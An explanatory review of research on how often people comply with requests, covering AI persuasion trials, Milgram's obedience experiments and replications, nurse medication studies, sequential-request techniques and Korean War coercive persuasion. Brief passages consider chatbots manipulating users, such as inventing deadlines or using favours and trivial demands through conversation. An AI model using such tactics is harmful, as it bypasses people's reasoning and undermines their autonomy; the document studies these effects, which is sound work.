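# How often people comply with persuasive AI systems

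## How compliance is defined and measured

Compliance with AI systems is the extent to which people do what an AI system advises, asks or orders. Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, which learn from text and produce it. The acts range from signing a petition to rearranging a pension. Social psychologists spent decades measuring how people respond to requests from other people before chatbots existed, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their methods. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, reported results from nearly 100,000 people who had interacted with AI systems in trials by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Gausen defines influence as an AI system convincing someone to act, believe or feel as they otherwise would not have. This is hard to measure mainly because researchers must work out what the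 person would have done, believed or felt without the AI system's influence.

### Compliance, obedience, attitudes and intentions

People comply when they do what another party has asked, advised or ordered, whether or not their beliefs change. A commuter who gives a coin to a charity collector because he rattled his bucket has complied, even if she thinks the charity is useless. In *Social Influence*, a review of the psychological research, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) define compliance as acquiescence to a request. They include implicit requests, such as a political advertisement that praises a candidate without asking for a vote, as long as the person recognises the pressure to respond in a particular way.

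Obedience is compliance with an order from someone whom the person regards as having authority, as when a driver pulls over because a police officer waves her in. In the best-known research on it, by Stanley Milgram, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Cialdini and Goldstein separate mere compliance from obedience by whether the authority rests on expertise or on rank. A patient takes a surgeon's word because the surgeon knows more, while a private does what the sergeant says because of the sergeant's position. A chatbot that answers medical questions has at most authority based on expertise, and software that assigns shifts in a warehouse has something closer to authority based on rank.

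An attitude is how favourably a person views something, and it can change while behaviour stays the same. Someone may think better of bicycles after reading an article on cycling and still drive to work the next morning. An intention is closer to action. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, describe intentions as instructions that people give themselves, such as to ring the dentist on Monday.

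People often don't do what they say they will. Prestwich (2015) cites a review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening in which a median of 47% of those who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who intended not to act did. At those rates, if a survey found 60 people in 100 willing to do something, about 35 of the 100 would do it. The gap between intention and action should be smaller for a click at the end of a survey, which takes less effort than these health behaviours, but it is unlikely to be zero. In experiments designed to change intentions, a medium-to-large change in what people intend produces only a small-to-medium change in what they do, according to Sheeran and Webb.

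Attitudes may be an even worse guide to behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to British adults about real petitions, and the researchers recorded both opinions and signatures. The versions of the AI that moved opinion most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Even so, an AI's effect on opinions is a poor proxy for its effect on behavior, and most earlier research on AI persuasion measured only opinions.

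### Advice, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

The form of a request also matters. Advice is a suggestion that the person is free to ignore and has often asked for, such as a friend's answer to the question of which phone to buy. A directive is an instruction to do a specific thing, as when a gym's app tells a member to do ten more squats. Persuasion is broader and includes any attempt to use communication to change what someone believes or does. A colleague who argues for a new cycle lane over lunch is persuading, whether or not anyone wanted to discuss it.

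Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a similar definition. For example, a landlord manipulates a viewer if he invents a rival tenant to get her to sign the lease today. Coercion uses threats or force to remove acceptable alternatives. A mugger who demands a wallet at knifepoint does not need to change the victim's mind about anything.

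In practice these categories overlap. A chatbot can give sound advice in one sentence and invent a deadline in the next. Researchers cannot tell from a high compliance rate alone which kind of pressure produced it, since nearly everyone complies with both a robber's demand for their wallet and a polite request to pass the salt.

### What a compliance rate depends on

A compliance rate is the share of people given a request, piece of advice or order who then carry it out. It depends most obviously on the request. Signing a petition takes a minute and an email address, while donating takes money, so the rate for one can't be used to estimate the rate for the other, even when the same AI makes both requests in the same conversation.

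A compliance rate also depends, less obviously, on the denominator, the group of people over whom the researcher takes the percentage. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed South Koreans to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, showed them an AI's recommended portfolio, and let them revise their choices. Of the 400, 323 (81%) changed something. Among those 323, 95% moved towards the recommendation, or about 77% of all participants. Those who revised went 51% of the way to the AI's portfolio on average, but the average falls to 41% if the 77 people who changed nothing count as zeros. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these figures as the rate at which people follow AI advice, but the most striking, 95%, is the least useful because it leaves out everyone who ignored the AI.

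The compliance rate also depends on whether dropouts are counted. If 100 people start a chat with a persuasive AI, 20 give up halfway, and 40 of the remaining 80 comply, the rate is 50% among those who finished and 40% among those who started. The people who left may well be the ones the AI annoyed, so it is safer to count everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, which is called intention-to-treat analysis.

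Researchers can check whether someone complied by asking them or by observing the act. Self-reports are easy to collect, and they are often the only option when the act happens weeks later in private, but people may forget what they did or misreport it to look sensible. Observation is stricter. In the petition trials, participants were first asked whether they were willing to sign, which measures intention. Those who said yes could then go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press the button. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a signature only if the person completed every step.

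Finally, a trial needs a control group of comparable people who do not receive the persuasion under test, because some people would comply anyway. In the petition trials, control participants also chatted with an AI, but on a neutral topic, so both groups experienced the novelty of talking to a machine for several minutes. Akbulut and colleagues instead had control participants flip over information cards that argued for one side. That comparison is harder for the AI to beat, because the treatment effect (the difference in outcome between treated and control groups) is then only what the conversation adds to the cards' arguments. Trials with different control conditions can therefore report different effects for equally persuasive systems.

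Everyone in the pension experiment received AI advice, so there was no unadvised group for comparison. Choi and colleagues instead randomly assigned each participant a recommendation for either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. This figure isolates the effect of the advice's content better than any other in the study, because people who simply wanted a second try at the task were equally likely to be in either group.

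### Rates, effects and odds

In a hypothetical study, 100 people talk to an AI that tries to get them to sign a petition, and 40 sign. Another 100 have a neutral chat, and 25 sign.

The compliance rate is 40% after the persuasive chat and 25% in the control group. The treatment effect is the difference, 15 percentage points, and the relative increase is 15 divided by 25, or 60%. The odds of signing are the number who signed divided by the number who did not: 40/60, or 0.67, in the chat group and 25/75, or 0.33, in the control group. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 2.

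So a paper can report the same result as 40%, 15 points, 60% or "twice the odds". Readers tend to take "twice the odds" to mean "twice as likely", but 40% is only 1.6 times 25%. An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the act was to begin with. The table keeps the odds ratio at 2 and varies the control group's rate.

| Control group's rate | Treated group's rate | Effect in points | Relative increase |
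|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 98% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 15.0 | 60% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 5% |

Relative figures exaggerate an intervention's effect most when the act is rare. In the top row, for example, "98% more" means one extra person in a hundred. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends giving both the absolute and the relative effect for yes-or-no outcomes, along with the numbers in each group. Readers can calculate both effects from the raw rates in the two groups. But in *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, a review of published trials, only 8% of trials reported both effects with a measure of their precision.

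### Why small samples mislead

If 9 of 20 people do what a chatbot tells them, the compliance rate is 45%, but a different 20 people from the same population could easily have included 6 or 12 who complied. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For 9 out of 20, the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples, gives a range of roughly 26% to 66%.

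A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. At 90 out of 200 the interval runs from about 38% to 52%, and at 900 out of 2,000 from about 43% to 47%. Differences between groups are less certain than single rates because both groups contribute error. In the petition example, with 100 people in each group, the interval for the 15-point effect runs from roughly 2 to 28 points, so the AI probably had some effect, but its size is very uncertain.

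A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the volunteers are unusually agreeable, or the request is unusually easy, a sample of 10,000 will give a very precise estimate of compliance that is too high for typical people or requests.

### Weight of advice

Much advice has no yes or no answer. Someone guesses a number, hears another number and settles somewhere in between. For these cases researchers use the weight of advice:

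weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a person who guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam covers 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The person moved 50 km of the 100 km toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

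Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of advice of 0.39 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.42). People gave more weight to advisers whose description suggested good advice (0.48) than poor advice (0.32). The true average may be somewhat lower, because the researchers found signs that studies with small weights had gone unpublished.

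The same average can correspond to different compliance rates, so 0.39 does not mean that 39% of people comply. An average of 0.5, for example, could come from everyone moving halfway toward the advice, or from half the people adopting it in full and the other half ignoring it. If compliance means adopting the advice in full, the rate is zero in the first case and 50% in the second.

The formula also works poorly when the final estimate falls outside the range between the first guess and the advice. Someone who guesses 499 km, is advised 500 and settles on 505 gets a weight of 6, though they barely changed their estimate. Someone who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, which researchers typically reset to zero. Bailey and colleagues point out that resetting these weights biases the average towards finding that people take advice, but they consider the problem minor because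 most final estimates fall between the first guess and the advice.

### What ethics rules keep out of the laboratory

Ethics rules limit how much people can be made to sacrifice in an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues state that causing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible, so they invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements that their AI promoted. Participants could give up at most a bonus of a few dollars. Hackenburg and colleagues used real petitions and real donations, but they also describe these acts as relatively low-cost. The pension in the Korean experiment was hypothetical, and the bonus that depended on it was at most 30,000 won (a little over $20).

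Obedience research faced the same limit long before chatbots. Cialdini and Goldstein noted that few obedience studies are experiments that measure behaviour, which they attributed to the constraints on research with human subjects. One substitute is role-play, in which participants act out what they think a real subject would do, but this reintroduces the gap between what people expect they would do and what they actually do.

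Compliance rates for easy acts probably overstate compliance with hard ones, since people carry out easy intentions more often. But no fixed adjustment converts one rate into the other, because people's motives also differ. A volunteer dividing up imaginary money has little reason to care about the AI's advice, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a real debt or a lump they have found may be much more willing to follow it.

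Sample size would be an obstacle even if the rules were looser, because costly acts are rare. Suppose a persuasive chat raised the share of people who give away £1,000 from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. A trial would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Across a million conversations, the same effect would lead 2,000 more people to give away £1,000 each.

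## Laboratory and field experiments with human requesters

The share of people who comply with another person's order or request ranges from almost none to almost all, sometimes within a single series of experiments. Milgram's obedience experiments, which began in 1961, are one such series. Later researchers have put robots in the experimenter's role.

### Milgram's procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) described 40 men aged 20 to 50 who answered an advertisement or a letter asking for volunteers for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and labourers. Each received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened after he arrived.

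Each man met a stern experimenter in a grey coat and a mild-mannered accountant of 47 who posed as another volunteer but worked for Milgram. The volunteer and the accountant drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the real volunteer always became the teacher. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, fixed an electrode to his wrist and sat the volunteer in front of a shock generator. It had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, with labels running from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The generator was fake, but every volunteer first felt a real 45-volt shock that seemed to come from it.

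The teacher read out pairs of words and then tested the learner's memory of them. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to give a shock, moving up one switch every time. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to each right one. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded once more after 315 volts and then made no further sound.

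Whenever a teacher hesitated, the experimenter responded with up to four scripted prods, in order. He began with "Please continue", then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped there, four stopped after 315, and five more stopped between 330 and 375. The other 26 (65%) went to the last switch. With only 40 people, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 50% to 78%.

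Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that only 1.2% of people would go to the end. Psychiatrists guessed about one in a thousand, as Milgram reported in *The Perils of Obedience*. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and fourteen laughed nervously. In the terms used earlier, this was obedience without coercion, because the men had nothing to lose by refusing. The experimenter had no power to punish them, and they had already earned the money.

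### How the rate moved between conditions

The 65% comes from one of 23 versions of the experiment. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the counts for each version against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. The table lists some of these versions. In all but the first, participants could also hear the learner cry out. Rows are labeled if he was closer.

| What happened in this version | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
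|---|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter left and could be reached by phone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
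| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The bottom row is the closest Milgram came to a control group. Those participants sat at the same generator and heard the same cries, but the experimenter did not tell them to raise the voltage. One in 40 went to the maximum voltage, compared with 25 in 40 when the experimenter told people to keep going up. The instructions therefore added about 60 percentage points. Very few treatment effects in social psychology are as large, and the difference rules out the idea that the participants simply enjoyed hurting people.

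Compliance also fell as participants got closer to the learner, from 62.5% when he was in the next room to 40% when he was in the same room and 30% when the participant had to hold his hand down. It was lower, too, when the experimenter was farther away. Fewer than a quarter of participants continued to the end after he left, though 15 of 40 did when he left recorded instructions behind. Participants with defiant peers had watched two people refuse and come to no harm, which may have shown them that refusing was possible.

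Smaller differences between Milgram's versions of the experiment are harder to trust. Psychology textbooks often mention that compliance fell to 47.5% when he moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, a nearby industrial city, and they usually attribute the difference to Yale's prestige. But two of the versions at Yale differed only in which actors played the experimenter and the learner, and their rates were 65% and 50%. Since the actors' manner or chance could produce that 15-point gap, the drop in Bridgeport may not have been due to prestige. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting when they analysed the versions together.

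"Meta-Milgram: An Empirical Synthesis of the Obedience Experiments" pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, and 323 of the 740 participants (43.6%) did so. This summarizes Milgram's work better than the well-known 65%, but it isn't an estimate of how obedient people are, because it depends on which versions he ran. Five more groups of 40 with defiant peers, obeying at the same 10% rate as his original group, would have lowered the pooled rate to about 36%.

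Eight of the fourteen features that Haslam and colleagues coded predicted obedience independently of the others. The strongest predictor was whether the experimenter gave explicit directions, followed by pressure from peers to disobey. Oddly, other things being equal, people obeyed a fellow participant who took over the experimenter's job slightly more than they obeyed a scientist. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this result may be unreliable. Still, 11 of 20 people obeyed a peer who had been put in charge, which suggests that the orders didn't have to come from a scientist in a lab coat.

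### Replications that stop at the tenth switch

No ethics board would now approve Milgram's full procedure, but Jerry Burger, an American psychologist, published a shortened version in 2009. In the version Burger copied, the learner first demands to be let out at 150 volts, the tenth switch. Of Milgram's 40 participants, 33 went past that point, and 26 of those 33 continued to 450 volts. Burger therefore ended each session as soon as it was clear whether the participant would go on after 150 volts. He also screened out people whom the experience might upset, and told everyone repeatedly that they could leave and keep their money. Elms (2009), who had worked as Milgram's research assistant, called it the first published attempt at a close replication in the United States in several decades, though he questioned how far it replicated the original.

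In Burger's basic version, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. If those 28 had gone on to the end at the same rate as Milgram's participants, about 55% of Burger's 40 would have reached 450 volts. Nobody can check this estimate, since people who had heard three times that they could leave might well have changed their minds later in the series.

Burger also tried a defiant peer, but as Miller noted in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*, this did not significantly reduce obedience, and 19 of 30 people (63%) were still willing to continue. This result is hard to compare with Milgram's 10% because the designs differed. Milgram used two rebels instead of one, and they walked out at 150 and 210 volts, so most of their influence came after the point at which Burger stopped. Burger's result therefore provides little evidence about whether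 peers can stop people at higher voltages.

Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, a Polish team, used the same shortcut in their 2017 paper *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015*, testing 40 men and 40 women on ten switches. According to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, 90% went to the highest switch. Six people refused when the learner was a woman and two when the learner was a man, so the comparison rests on only eight refusals.

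This 90% is the share of people who pressed the tenth switch, whereas Milgram's 65% is the share who pressed the thirtieth, so the difference doesn't show that people have become more obedient. All 40 men in Milgram's 1963 paper pressed the tenth switch, although their learner had not yet made a sound.

The learner's words at that point also matter. In a more recent Polish experiment, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) removed the learner's final demand for release to spare participants stress. That demand was the original reason for treating 150 volts as a turning point. Of the participants who only tested the learner, 90% pressed all ten switches, compared with 77.5% of those who had first spent about eight minutes teaching him the material. The difference could easily be chance (the odds ratio for refusing was 2.61,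 with an interval from 0.73 to 9.32). But those who had taught him needed more prodding, which suggests that even a short acquaintance made them more reluctant.

### Whether participants believed in the shocks

An experiment on harmful obedience only works if participants believe they are doing harm. Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, his participants believed they were. The men in his first experiment later rated how painful the last shocks had been on a scale of 1 to 14, and their average rating was 13.4.

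Gina Perry, a historian of psychology, found an unpublished analysis in Milgram's archive that complicates this. In it, Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata compared how far participants went with how strongly they said they had believed the shocks were real. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of the experiment's 23 versions, people who fully believed the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average than people who did not. Across the 656 questionnaires they had, 56% of respondents had defied the experimenter at some point. Perry told Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter.

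Suppose, for simplicity, that half the participants believed and half had doubts. If "two and a half times" compares probabilities, 20% of the believers obeyed the experimenter to the end. If it compares odds, about a third did. Either way, obedience among believers is well below the famous 65% but far above the one in a thousand that the psychiatrists predicted.

The philosophers and psychologists Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris looked at the same archive and disagreed. They wrote in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that the obedient and the disobedient reported very similar levels of belief. They also asked why people would have been so upset if they had known the shocks were fake. They counted 20 replications around the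 world, with varying degrees of fidelity, in which many people followed harmful instructions. One had no shock machine for participants to doubt, and instead required them to make discouraging remarks to job applicants until the applicants failed a test.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each side groups participants. Perry's team compared full believers with everyone else, which puts people with a passing doubt in the same group as those who were sure it was a hoax. A harder problem is that Milgram asked about belief after telling participants that the learner was unhurt. A man who had just gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember having suspected something. That would produce a link between reported doubt and obedience even if doubt had played no part at the time. The archive can't separate these explanations, so the safest reading is that disbelief inflated Milgram's obedience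 rates by an unknown amount but doesn't fully explain them.

The experimenter's conduct is another reason for caution. Haslam and colleagues pointed out that tapes show he often went beyond the four scripted prods. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critical history published in 2026, cites evidence that Milgram refined the procedure in advance until it produced high compliance. A rate from a procedure tuned to produce obedience shows what is possible, but it is likely to be higher than the rate in situations that haven't been tuned.

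### Why they continued

Milgram thought that his participants had entered an "agentic state", in which a person stops feeling responsible for his actions and sees himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes. The main rival theory is engaged followership. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012) argued that people do terrible things because they identify with an authority who presents those things as virtuous. On this view, the men at Yale pressed the switches because they believed in science and wanted to help.

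Supporters of this theory most often cite the prods. The first three are requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, and they usually worked. The last is the only outright order, and everyone who heard it refused. If people had been obeying orders, it should have worked best.

Grzyb and Dolinski disagree, arguing that a polite request from someone in authority is already an implied command, as when a manager asks whether an employee could possibly stay late. With the fourth prod, the experimenter also told people they had no choice after they had been promised that they could leave, so the prod may have failed because it was plainly untrue. The experimenter only used it on people who had just rejected three other prods, which put it at a disadvantage regardless of its wording.

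They also cite a recent experiment in which researchers described the memory test as commercial market research. Obedience was just as high as when the purpose was scientific, but it should have been lower if devotion to science was the cause. New work on the tapes points in a similar direction. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recorded sessions to see whether participants followed the rules of the memory test, according to PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026). Robbins explained in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that those who kept giving shocks had stopped following the full protocol. Volunteers who cared about the science would presumably have run the test properly, since shocks given outside the protocol provide no information about memory.

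The agentic state explanation also has problems. When Milgram asked participants to divide up responsibility for the learner's suffering, the fully obedient gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves, whereas people who felt like mere instruments should have given him nearly all of it.

Another possible explanation is that it is awkward to defy someone to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski report from earlier research that an average of 11% of participants went to the end in versions where they could stop without directly confronting the experimenter, compared with 55% in versions where stopping meant a confrontation. This fits the drop in obedience when the experimenter left the room. Participants may also have had several motives at once. Hollander and Turowetz (2018) used interviews recorded right after the sessions to defend that view in *Multiple compliant processes*.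 They were arguing against Haslam and Reicher, who had interpreted the same interviews as support for engaged followership.

The theories make different predictions for machines. If people obey mainly to avoid embarrassment, they should obey software less than they would a man in a grey coat, because they have little reason to fear offending software. If they obey mainly because they believe in the cause, it should matter less who or what gives the instructions.

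### Nurses and doubtful medication orders

Two hospital studies tested compliance outside the laboratory. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on 22 ward nurses. A stranger using a doctor's name phoned each nurse and asked them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he would sign the paperwork when he arrived. The researchers had invented the drug and left a box of harmless capsules on the ward, labelled with a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The order therefore exceeded the labelled maximum and broke the hospital's rule against taking medication orders by phone.

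Twenty-one of the 22 nurses (95%) prepared the dose and set off to give it before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused. All 21 student nurses they asked said the same.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 and got the opposite result. Only 2 of their 18 nurses (11%) were ready to give the overdose. Both samples were small, but the confidence intervals are far apart, at roughly 78% to 99% for the first study and 3% to 33% for the second.

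Rank and Jacobson had changed several features of Hofling's experiment. They used Valium, a real drug that nurses knew well, so a nurse could recognise the overdose without relying on an unfamiliar label. The nurses also knew the doctor's name and could talk to colleagues, whereas Hofling's nurses had dealt with the call alone. A decade had passed as well, and the researchers thought that nurses had become more willing to challenge doctors and more worried about lawsuits.

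Because these conditions all changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. The familiar drug and the chance to consult seem the most likely causes, since both gave the nurse a reason to trust her own judgement over the caller's. Milgram's defiant peers had a similar effect. The doctor's familiar name is an unlikely cause, because it should have made the order more credible. Like hoax callers who pose as police officers, Hofling's caller had only a confident voice and a title the listener could not check.

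Either study can mislead when cited alone, because Hofling suggests that nurses will do nearly anything a doctor tells them, and Rank and Jacobson suggest that they will not.

### Ordinary requests

Most requests come from people with no authority, and these requests succeed more often than the people making them expect. In a typical experiment by the social psychologist Vanessa Bohns, participants guess how many strangers they will have to approach before a certain number agree to a favour, and then go out and ask. In one early study by Francis Flynn and Bohns (then publishing as Vanessa Lake), people who needed five strangers to fill in a questionnaire expected to ask about 20 but needed to ask only about 10. In a 2016 review covering more than 14,000 requests to strangers, Bohns put the average underestimate at 48%.

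Requesters also underestimate compliance when the request is improper. In one experiment, participants asked strangers to write the word "pickle" in ink in what they said was a library book. The participants expected fewer than 30% to agree, but 64% did, many of them objecting as they wrote.

Bohns's explanation is that the person asking a favour thinks about how much trouble it will be, while the person being asked also thinks about how rude it would be to say no. This is a milder form of the awkwardness in Milgram's laboratory, and it depends heavily on being face to face. When Mahdi Roghanizad and Bohns had participants ask strangers to complete a survey either in person or by email, the requests in person were 34 times as effective, though the participants had expected little difference. An email from a stranger is much easier to ignore than a live conversation, so this ratio doesn't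 apply directly to a chatbot, but it does show that compliance rates for requests made in person don't carry over to text.

Roseanna Sommers and Bohns applied the idea to police searches, which courts often allow if the person agreed to them. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), they asked 103 people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over so that an experimenter could look through them in another room, and 100 did. Most people in a separate group, who were asked to imagine the same request, thought a reasonable person would refuse.

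In a second study, the experimenter told participants that they had the right to say no. This did not significantly reduce compliance or make people feel freer to refuse. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to protect people with a notice, although participants who trusted the university to treat their phones responsibly may not have felt they needed protection. A police officer's request puts more pressure on people, but they also have more to lose by agreeing.

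### Requests made in sequence

Milgram asked participants to increase the shocks they gave a stranger by 15 volts at a time, up to 450 volts, so each decision was only about a small increase. Some psychologists see this as an example of the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested the technique on Californian householders in 1966 by asking them to put up a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" in front of their homes. Without an earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had agreed two weeks before to display a small sign about safe driving. The usual explanation is that doing a small favour leads people to see themselves as helpful in such matters.

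The door-in-the-face technique works in the opposite direction, with the requester asking for something enormous, getting a refusal and then asking for what he wanted. In a 1975 study, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for a day, and 17% agreed. They first asked other students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. All of these students refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. In a follow-up, the technique failed when a different person made the second request, which suggests that people had agreed in order to return what looked like a concession.

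These famous effects of 59 and 33 points aren't typical. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find smaller effects on average. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed the research on the foot-in-the-door in 1983 and found that nearly half the studies showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. A year later, James Dillard and colleagues concluded that both techniques have small effects even under the best conditions. The average correlations in such reviews are mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. If about half of people would comply anyway, correlations of this size amount to a gain of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

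Even that estimate may be too high for what people actually do. In 2012, Thomas Feeley and colleagues pooled 35 years of door-in-the-face studies and separated agreeing to a request from carrying it out. The correlation was 0.13 for agreeing and 0.05 for carrying out the request, and they could not distinguish the latter from zero.

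## Compliance in captivity, in high-control groups and under threat

Unlike the volunteers in the experiments above, prisoners cannot refuse and go home, and their captors can repeat a demand for months while deciding what they eat and whom they meet. In *Brainwashing* (1960), the American psychologist Edgar Schein called the Chinese Communist version of this pressure "coercive persuasion". Under it, nearly every American prisoner in the Korean War cooperated in small ways, but very few changed sides.

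### Prisoners in the Korean War

Chinese and North Korean forces captured 7,190 Americans between 1950 and 1953. Of these, 2,730 died in the camps and 4,428 came home, according to *POW* (1955), the report of the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War. The US defence secretary had appointed the committee amid press reports of mass collaboration.

Schein contrasted Soviet interrogators, who isolated a prisoner, with the Chinese, who surrounded him with prisoners further along in their "reform". Members of study groups of ten or twelve across China wrote their life stories, criticised themselves and one another, and argued until everyone supported the official line. The Korean camps also had lectures and discussion groups. The captors usually separated officers from their men, removed anyone who began to act as a leader, and put cooperative prisoners in charge.

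In *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), Albert Biderman drew on long interviews with returned airmen to sort the methods that made them compliant into eight types.

| Method | Examples |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Solitary confinement |
| Control of what the prisoner perceives | Darkness, bright light, monotonous food |
| Exhaustion | Too little food or sleep, very long interrogations |
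| Threats | Death, never going home, harm to family |
| Occasional favours | Promises, rewards for partial compliance |
| Displays of total power | Taking cooperation for granted |
| Humiliation | Filth, insults, lack of privacy |
| Trivial demands | Minute rules, forced writing |

Biderman left torture off the list because interrogators rarely used violence in systematic attempts to get a confession, and the attempts that included it were especially likely to fail. Making a prisoner stand at attention for hours or days had advantages for the interrogator. The prisoner's own effort caused the pain, so he used up his willpower fighting himself, and he kept believing that something worse would happen if he sat down.

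The physicians Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff studied military and civilian prisoners, including defectors and resisters, for *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination*. They and Biderman found that the captors used old police methods. Schein thought it very doubtful that the captors had adapted Ivan Pavlov's research on conditioned reflexes, as a popular theory held.

Most of the eight methods require control over someone's body or surroundings, which a chatbot doesn't have. Occasional favours, trivial demands and a show of knowing everything can work through conversation alone. But the interrogators combined their methods, so we can't tell from the prisoners' accounts how effective any one of them would be by itself.

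### Why the Korean figures differ so widely

The committee's report contains several possible compliance rates, and they run from nearly everyone to almost no one.

| What the count covers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Told interrogators more than name, rank, number and date of birth | Nearly all | Near 100% |
| Signed a germ-warfare confession, among men under duress | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| Came under investigation for their conduct | 565 of 4,428 | 13% |
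| Remained suspects after investigation | 192 of 4,428 | 4% |
| Refused to go home | 21 of about 4,450 | 0.5% |

The first row counts the easiest form of compliance. A prisoner who described his home town had broken the rule, even if he revealed nothing useful. The captors then used small concessions to get larger ones, a method similar to the foot-in-the-door technique. They had a man write a short autobiography, accused him of lying over any discrepancy, and demanded a longer one. Schein, in a passage quoted by Global Dashboard, wrote that most prisoners collaborated at some point by doing things that seemed trivial to them but that the Chinese could exploit.

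Germ-warfare confessions were much more serious, because they supported the false charge that American aircraft had spread disease. The 49% is high partly because it counts only the prisoners whom the captors pressed to confess. The figure also depends on what counts as duress. Biderman found that the Chinese had made some attempt to extract a false confession from about half of the 235 airmen they returned after the armistice, but had used their full range of coercive methods on only a few of them.

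Even among these prisoners, the number who confessed depended on what counted as a confession. One might sign an ambiguous statement, while another wrote a confession full of deliberate contradictions or confessed and then retracted it. Biderman arranged such responses on a scale from complete resistance to complete compliance, and found that everyone who faced sustained pressure fell between the extremes. Depending on where one draws the line between resistance and compliance, all of them complied or none did. He also noticed that the interrogators tripled their success rate with practice.

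The rows on investigations are closer to a measure of voluntary misconduct than of compliance. The military did not court-martial men when it had evidence of duress, so the count could leave out prisoners who complied under pressure. By July 1955, courts martial had convicted six men, and 112 cases were still pending.

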